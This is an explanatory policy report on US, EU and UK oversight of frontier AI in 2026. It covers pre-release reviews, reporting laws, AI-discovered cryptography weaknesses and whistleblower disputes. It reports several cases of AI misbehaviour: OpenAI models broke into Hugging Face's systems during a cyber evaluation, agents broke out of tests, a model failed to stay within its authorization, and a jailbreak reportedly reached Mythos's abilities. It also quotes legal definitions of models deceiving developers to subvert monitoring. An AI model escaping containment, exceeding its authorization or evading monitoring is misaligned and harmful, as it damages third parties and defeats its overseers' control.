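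The company Legion Legaltech made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the urgency. A legally doubtful order can still be very effective, because a company that receives one on a Friday evening is likely to comply before challenging it.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Fable was offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

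OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that on 26 June the model went to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as organisations whose participation the company had "shared with the government". The difference matters because a government that approves the customers has more control than one that only receives their names.

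OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below "Critical", its highest category for cyber risk. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted the arrangement because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. But it argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

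CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company "the green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. After 13 days of restricted access, GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

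### The August framework and later releases

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Two days later an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. What is publicly known comes mostly from people briefed at a White House meeting on 4 August. Besides leaving out open models, the framework reportedly has these features, which Axios lists:

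- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, not a single office.
- Many companies with less advanced systems will probably remain outside the scheme.
- It is unclear who can be a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one.

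The limits and logs are sensible because a model without its safeguards would be valuable to steal. Spreading the review over several offices is harder to judge, since it brings in more expertise but a developer may not know whose objection counts.

A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that secrecy favours the big companies because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. The framework was still secret in mid-October. One unknown, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, was whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

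Since then, the publicly known delays have come from developers. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that it might reach the "Critical" level, then released it in stages in September, beginning with selected organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). At the end of that month it dropped the release of a newer Astra model, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization (Parks, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI presented both as its own decisions. The staged release of Astra looks much like what the government had asked for in June, so the company may have adopted the government's preference without being asked again.

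### The argument that this is licensing

In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though he accepts that no single step created one. His argument depends on four claims, some stronger than others.

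He begins with the government's power to remove a model. Ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department made Fable and Mythos unavailable to everyone, which shows that companies were not free of government control that summer. But the department withdrew the models after release, whereas a licensing office decides beforehand. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing because it came after the fact, without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

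Conner also claims that the treatment of Anthropic worked as a threat to other companies. He is certain that OpenAI took note of it when the government asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later. He has no direct evidence of OpenAI's motives, and the company had other reasons to cooperate, such as helping to shape the framework. Still, OpenAI publicly called the restriction undesirable and accepted it within days, so it was probably thinking about what would happen if it refused.

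He also points to July, when OpenAI released the model widely only after government tests and a reported green light. The White House replies that the order bars mandatory licensing, that all tests and meetings are voluntary, and that nobody gave permission because nobody needed it. This is mostly right about the order, although the licensing clause only withholds a power and does not forbid licensing under other laws. It is much less convincing about OpenAI's position, because the company, though it did not need a permit, had just watched the government ban a competitor's model by letter.

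The weakest part of the argument is the last claim, that the framework makes the arrangement permanent because the government now sets the standard, influences who gets early access and decides when companies may release a model. The reported framework is voluntary, with no known penalty for staying out. Its text is secret, so neither Conner nor the White House can cite a clause that settles the matter. The law firm Ropes & Gray predicts more cautiously that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, it tends to become an expected standard, and companies that stay out face informal pressure.

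The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, makes the same charge as the administration's opponents. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary preapproval regime and treats the events of June as proof. Partisanship is therefore a poor explanation for the complaint, though both organisations were writing about the same two cases.

"Licensing in effect" is a fair description of what happened with GPT-5.6. The government asked the developer to delay the release, and the developer waited until officials were satisfied. Whether later models also had to satisfy officials before release has not been established. A clear test would be a company refusing a review and releasing its model anyway, but no such case is publicly known.

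Conner worries more about discretion without rules than about testing itself. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But he argues that under secret criteria, a president could accept one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the other's, or delay a model whose maker competes with a firm his family has invested in. These abuses are hypothetical, but published criteria would make them easier to detect, which is a good reason to publish the criteria whatever one thinks of this administration.

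### One official, and other gaps

The Federation of American Scientists objects to how section 3 concentrates authority. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. For instance, if the benchmark contains a badly designed task, the same office that approved the task would have to notice the flaw.

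The order softens this a little, because several departments build the benchmark together and the director has to consult other officials. But all of them work for the same president, and the director doesn't need the other officials' agreement.

Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers. The proposal would add time and cost to a review that may last only 30 days. The assessors also wouldn't be independent of the government, because the Defense Department pays for much of their work. They could find technical mistakes but would offer less protection against political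 pressure.

She also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organisation performs. This would be cheap and reveal nothing about the classified test. A regional hospital chain could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant would have some basis for a complaint.

The Congressional Research Service also reviewed the order in July, before the framework existed, and found that a voluntary scheme misses dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Thirty days should be enough for automated cyber tests that take hours or days, but the laboratory trial with biology novices took eight weeks. The government would need a much longer review if it extended the scheme to such uplift studies.

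The order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear what money and staff the agencies have for a benchmark that needs constant updating as models improve. A company that takes part may also face probing questions about its training data, its model's design and the results of its own attacks on its safeguards. Its answers would be stored in federal systems, where they would attract spies, as would the clearinghouse's list of flaws.

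### Europe's powers and Britain's cooperation

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider and, if these are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after its scientific panel raises an alert. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, and it can request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including access to source code.

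If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request that the provider reduce the risk and, where necessary, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request, refuses access or breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

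None of this requires the Commission's approval before a release, so in a European version of the Fable case, the model would have stayed on sale while the Commission asked for documents and perhaps ran its own tests. Anthropic would have known which article it was accused of breaking and could have gone to court. This process is much fairer to the developer, but it would be too slow if the jailbreak had really given anyone access to Mythos's full abilities. It is still uncertain how the powers work in practice, and the Commission's inquiries into agents that broke out of tests may be their first serious trial.

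| | Access to the model | Can it stop a release? | Are the criteria public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | By agreement, up to 30 days before partners get it | Not under the order; export law has served as a substitute | No |
| European Commission | By legal demand | No prior approval, but it can request restriction or recall | Yes, in the AI Act |
| UK AISI | By agreement | No | It publishes many results, but sets no threshold for release |

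British testing is cooperative. Besides working on Fable's safeguards, UK AISI contributed to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) by evaluating the model's alignment and how well people can monitor it. The institute cannot block a release by refusing a licence, so developers have less reason to hide a weak result from it, but one that disliked its findings could release the model anyway or stop cooperating. The institute also publishes far more than the NSA is likely to, so outsiders can argue about the flaws in a test such as Zero Energy.

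Cooperation also depends on the US government. Taken literally, the June order barred all foreign nationals, including British government testers, from accessing Fable and Mythos. If the American framework prevents companies from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments, UK AISI could lose early access to the American models it most needs to test. UK AISI can test open models more easily because it can download them without anyone's consent.

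### Proposals in Congress

Most participants in the summer's disputes want clearer rules. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. He describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

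According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 outlines rules for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models.

Anthropic has also circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. As The Next Web described it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have reversed what happened in June, when the company lost its product before hearing the evidence. If Anthropic is right about Amazon's finding, the government could not have met that standard. But the standard might also prevent officials from blocking a model when they had good evidence of a serious danger but could not yet show that it was imminent. Safety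 advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. This makes a testing law more likely, but any bill still needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. He has little reason to sign one that limits his discretion, unless developers persuade him that they would rather have fixed rules than negotiate each release. Hearings are more likely in the short term because they need only a majority. A committee could call the officials who handled Fable and GPT-5.6 and demand the framework.

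## Reporting capabilities and risk assessments

A government that has not tested a model itself depends on what the developer tells it. A capability report describes what a model can do, how dangerous the developer thinks that is, and what the developer has done about the danger. It differs from an incident report, which describes something that went wrong. If tests show that an agent can take over a hospital network, the result belongs in a capability report, even if nobody has ever used the agent to attack a hospital.

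The US government began requiring capability reports in 2023 and stopped in 2025. The main reporting requirements now come from California and the European Union. Neither seems to have required a report of the most worrying capability finding of 2026, that unreleased models had discovered weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

### The federal duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about it. Any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model, or intended to, had to keep the government informed about:

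- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured against theft;
- the model's results in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was supposed to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no such results to report.

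In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report information including their safety test results. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security also ran a pilot survey that year. The government published neither the reports nor the survey responses, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies reported or whether any official acted on the information.

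In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to make the reports regular. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that decided in February to begin a run in May would have had to declare it by mid-April. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. Under the Defense Production Act, wilful failure to report can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a large developer, but the threat of prison might well deter its executives from breaking the rule.

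While the order was in force, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) identified problems that limited the government's use of the information it received. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper considered existing definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague. A vague reporting duty can lead companies to report too much because they fear liability, or too little because they are unsure whether the law protects what they share.

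The duty ended when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the bureau never finalized its rule. CAISI still sees many test results under its voluntary agreements, but the government lost the right to hear about large training runs in advance and to ask every developer how well it guards its weights.

### Reports to the public

California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework on its website and to follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it chooses safeguards, when it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from its own internal use. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

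A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller frontier developers have to provide little more than basic product information: the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can include all of this in a system card, the long document that many of them already publish with a new model.

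The statute does not specify how detailed a summary must be. A developer could perhaps satisfy it by stating that its agent stayed below the company's threshold for cyberattacks, without giving the number of attempts or the token budget. The developer may also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

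Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework also breaks the law. This makes previously voluntary promises enforceable, which is probably the statute's best feature, but cautious lawyers will advise companies to promise less. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

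### Reports in confidence

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. Secrecy is easier to justify for them than for information about a product on sale, because a summary might reveal what an unreleased model can do and how the company guards it.

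The EU asks for much more. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. This is the nearest surviving equivalent of the American notice about training runs. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also asks signatories to give the EU AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report.

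In the model report, the developer must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, what the safety margin is, and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report must also describe the evaluations and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one. Even five samples might show an official that an agent failed a hacking task only because it refused to try. The developer must also attach the reports of external evaluators or explain why there are none. For the most capable models, updates are due at least every six months.

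The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires redactions. The public may get a summary, but only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| Document | Recipient | Timing | Who can read it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | Public | Yearly review; 30 days for material changes | Anyone, apart from redactions | $1 million per violation |
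| SB 53 transparency report | Public | By deployment | Anyone, apart from redactions | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months by default | State officials | $1 million per violation |
| EU model report | EU AI Office | By market release, or slightly later with an interim report | AI Office; at most a summary for the public | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

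The code is voluntary, so the European fine is for breaking the AI Act itself. A provider that has not signed the code must demonstrate compliance another way. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, 600 times the Californian maximum for one violation.

### How much California can check

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is the fullest study of SB 53 in practice. It starts with the dilemma that a government acting too early may entrench a bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence needed to decide. It relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

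So far, the reporting rules rely much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The European Commission can run a model or demand the logs of a test, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to do either. Suppose a developer reports that its agent succeeded in 5% of attempts on simulated hospital networks. The office could compare this with the company's published framework and notice if the threshold had changed since last year, but it could not find out whether the testers stopped each run too early or left out a second set of runs with worse results. The Attorney General can sue over a misleading statement, but only if someone first suspects that it is misleading.

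Singer and colleagues accept much of this. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Two members of the writing group and an adviser now work for organisations with a stake in the law. One member has joined the Office of Emergency Services, the other has joined Anthropic, and the adviser has joined OpenAI. A reader may want to discount their confidence in the general approach a little, though these ties don't invalidate their findings.

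The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should help, because an auditor can look at material that the company doesn't publish. California could adopt the same audit requirement and keep the rest of its system.

### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

All these reports are timed to a calendar or a product launch, but a dangerous discovery can come at any time, often in a model that is months from release. O'Brien and colleagues therefore proposed a separate reporting channel, based loosely on how security researchers handle software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the maker privately and waits, often for about 90 days, so that the maker can fix it before it becomes public.

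In the proposed version, a finder (the developer or an independent researcher) who obtains evidence that a model has a dangerous ability reports it to a coordinator, a US government office that Congress would designate. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the important ones to defenders, the agencies and companies able to reduce the danger. Each type of danger would have a lead agency, so nobody could assume someone else was dealing with it. Developers would keep response plans and set up a way for outsiders to report what they find.

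For instance, if a developer found that its agent could take over hospital networks, the coordinator might bring in CISA and the health department. With the hospitals' permission, they could use the agent to look for weak points in real hospitals while the developer held back the release.

The analogy with software flaws is imperfect. A software maker can patch a flaw, which ends the problem once users install the patch, but a capability will probably appear in other companies' models within months, whatever the first developer does. Early notice is therefore useful only if defenders can strengthen something in the meantime. They can strengthen hospital networks, and perhaps defenses against biological threats if companies that sell DNA tighten their checks, but it is harder to see what they could strengthen against a model that is good at deception. O'Brien and colleagues also limited their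 proposal to American companies and law.

Congress has not set up such a system, but several companies and agencies had been improvising one for months before this became known in December 2026.

### The cryptography case

Two sets of discoveries are easy to confuse because both came from AI companies and became public within a few days of each other. The first, which Anthropic published, concerns lattices, the mathematics behind several new standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers). The second concerns cryptography already in wide use, and its details are secret.

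Anthropic handled the lattice results much as a security researcher would. It shared them on 16 November with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body of cryptographers that advises on how to disclose a break, and informed the government. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported the group's launch amid online speculation about AI breakthroughs. Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day. The cryptographers concluded that the new attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. Readers can check this conclusion against the mathematics. The cryptographers advised everyone to continue the move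 to post-quantum cryptography.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing the secret findings in private since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

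On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies withheld their methods and the exact timing. Both now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, which they had expected to take several years.

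Judged against the O'Brien proposal, the first step went well because the finders reported early, although apparently no law required them to. SB 53's transparency reports and the European model report are required only when a model is released, and California's narrow definition of catastrophic risk probably excludes such a discovery from the internal-use summaries too.

The weak point is the coordinator, the NSA, which both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. Nobody outside the agency can answer that, and he presents no evidence that it did. But even if the NSA behaves perfectly, its interest in leaving some flaws open makes it a poor choice, because defenders have to trust the coordinator's advice. VandeHei replies, in effect,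 that no other federal agency has the skill and staff for the job. Congress could keep that expertise and still give decisions about disclosure to an office that does not break codes.

Defenders received very uneven information. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, received a briefing, and eight technology companies endorsed the government's guidance the day it appeared. An ordinary bank learned only that some of its cryptography might be weaker than it had thought. Soghoian notes that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms, and he understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Without those details, outsiders had to guess. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several specific methods but does not state that anyone has broken them. One respected engineer inferred from this list that the discovery might be an attack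 on 256-bit elliptic curves, which are common across the internet. The security writer Bruce Schneier said that a reliable source had told him much the same. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

### How much to publish

A disclosure could include some or all of these details: that a weakness exists, which algorithm it affects, how severe it is, and how the attack works. Almost nobody wants the companies to publish a working attack now, and the disagreement is about whether they should name the algorithm.

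The case for silence is stronger than it was ten years ago because cheaper searching makes a hint more useful. A rival who knows that a particular algorithm has a weakness can point a strong model at it and keep paying for computation until the model finds something. But the government could not tell operators what to remove without giving that hint. By 4 December foreign intelligence services could read the same list as the engineer, while many defenders were still unsure what the warning meant. Soghoian fears a rushed migration that costs more than a planned one and takes important systems down. Officials would have done better to name the affected algorithms, give a rough level of severity, and keep the method secret.

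Secrecy also makes findings harder to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, discusses these attacks. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anybody could run the code and see whether it recovered the keys. A subtle speed-up like the AES result is harder to confirm. Even a computer-checked proof depends on whether somebody stated the theorem correctly, which often takes a human expert to judge. The NSA surely has such experts, but everyone else has to trust their conclusions.

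The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei thought it unclear whether all three had. The joint statement mentions no pause and cites an argument against slowing down. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users can do, and see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules.

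The statement cites an argument from Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She wants companies to be careful about what they disclose but not to slow the research itself, since nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She is right that discoveries cross borders, but a pause of a few months could still give the most important systems time to migrate. Intelligence officials reportedly fear that China could steal the work, which would be quicker than rediscovering it.

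An open-ended pause would be a mistake, however. The lattice research tested the standards everyone is now moving to, and a ban on such work would leave them less thoroughly examined. Requiring clearances would cause a similar problem, because CIRG lists members in Singapore, Switzerland, France and Germany, some of whom might never get one. A right to a first look is the most reasonable of the three proposals, provided it has a deadline after which the finder may consult outside experts.

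A company that expects to lose a product or a line of research because of a report has a reason to look less hard for dangers, or to describe them more mildly. Developers told the government what they had found, and the government asked them to stop. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, though he gives no names or number. If he is right, White House assurances that companies need no permission to release a model are hard to believe.

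### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Because officials can check so little themselves, they may learn that a report is misleading only from someone inside the company. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from telling certain people that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. It also may not punish them for doing so. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they are protected even if they turn out to be wrong.

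Employees may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and tell officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

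In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances it also protects people who go public, for instance when the danger is imminent.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The company gave no further details.

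Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly.

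The two accounts could both be true. An employee may talk to an evaluator as part of the job and still share something that a policy forbids, and a company may enforce a real policy more readily against people who have become inconvenient. The messages and policies would probably settle the matter, but neither side has published them.

SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is entirely right, because it does not protect employees who report to an outside evaluator such as METR or to another AI company. Both the Californian and the European rules ask large developers to disclose what part outside evaluators played, but this is of little use if staff are afraid to speak to the evaluators. California could extend the protection to reports made to evaluators whom a developer has engaged. Until it does, a developer and its evaluator could agree in writing, before the work starts,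 on what employees may share.

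## Reporting incidents

A developer may also learn that an agent is dangerous when it does harm. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing two of its models, they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Since January, California had required developers to report certain AI incidents, but the state concluded that its law did not cover this one. European officials are still deciding whether OpenAI broke European law.

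### Incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and misuse

Suppose a developer tests an agent on a copy of a clinic's network that is supposed to have no connection to the internet. Four different things might then be worth reporting:

- An incident is an event that does harm. The agent gets onto the internet and deletes a real clinic's appointments.
- A near miss is an event that could easily have done harm. The agent gets onto the internet and finds the clinic's login page, but an engineer happens to notice and stops the run.
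- A vulnerability is a weakness, whether or not anything has happened yet. An engineer finds the gap in the test network before any agent does.
- A misuse report is about a person. A customer orders the released agent to attack the clinic, and the developer passes on what it knows about him.

Each report is needed by different people. The clinic needs the incident report to restore its appointments, and the authorities need it because they may have to warn others. The near-miss report is most useful to other developers, whose test networks may have the same gap. The faulty software's maker needs to know about the vulnerability, preferably before the public does. The police need the misuse report, and so do other AI companies the banned customer may try next.

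One event can require several reports. If the agent escaped through an unknown flaw in commercial software, the developer should tell both the clinic and the software's maker. The laws on AI incidents follow these distinctions only loosely, and California's excludes many events that people would ordinarily call incidents.

### What developers must report, and how fast

Under SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

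- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

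The weights and loss-of-control elements require an injury. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Only the deception element can apply before any harm occurs. New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which compares the three acts.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports, which METR (2026) summarises alongside the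 American rules.

| Rule | Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 72 hours |
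| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | As above | 5 days |
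| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | As above | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | As above | 15 days |

If a developer learned on 1 March 2027 that it had lost control of an agent and that a patient had died as a result, it would have to report to New York and Illinois by 4 March, to the AI Office by 11 March and to California by 16 March. If other patients were still in danger, it would also have to alert a suitable American authority by 2 March.

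The deadlines also start at different moments. In California the developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident, and a cautious company might claim that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. New York applies a "reasonable belief" standard, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May draft of the Illinois act, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The reasonable belief standard is better because it leaves less room for delay. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that New York's governor highlighted the shorter deadline when she signed the original act in December 2025.

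The definitions of an incident matter more than the deadlines. If a hospital's agent stays under its operator's control but recommends a dose that kills a patient, the death could count as a serious incident in Europe. It would not count as a critical safety incident in California, because nobody lost control of the model, stole its weights or was deceived by it.

California also asks for much less information than the European code. Its form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. Amending the report later is optional. According to METR, the European code requires a developer to analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events and list what it has done or recommends. The developer must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and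 a final report within 60 days after that. A regulator needs most of this information to prevent further incidents.

California, Illinois and New York may each let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. Illinois allows this only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois and New York can seek penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, three times California's maximum.

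Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs them to the same confidential portal that developers use. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. In principle, a victim could report an incident that the developer missed or kept quiet about, if it met the definition.

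### What happened in July 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion happened during an internal evaluation of what OpenAI's models could do in cybersecurity. Hugging Face runs a large online repository of AI models and datasets. The main public events were these:

- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion in a blog post, according to Fortune (2026).
- 21 July: OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, "even more capable" model, and dates the intrusion to the week before the announcement.
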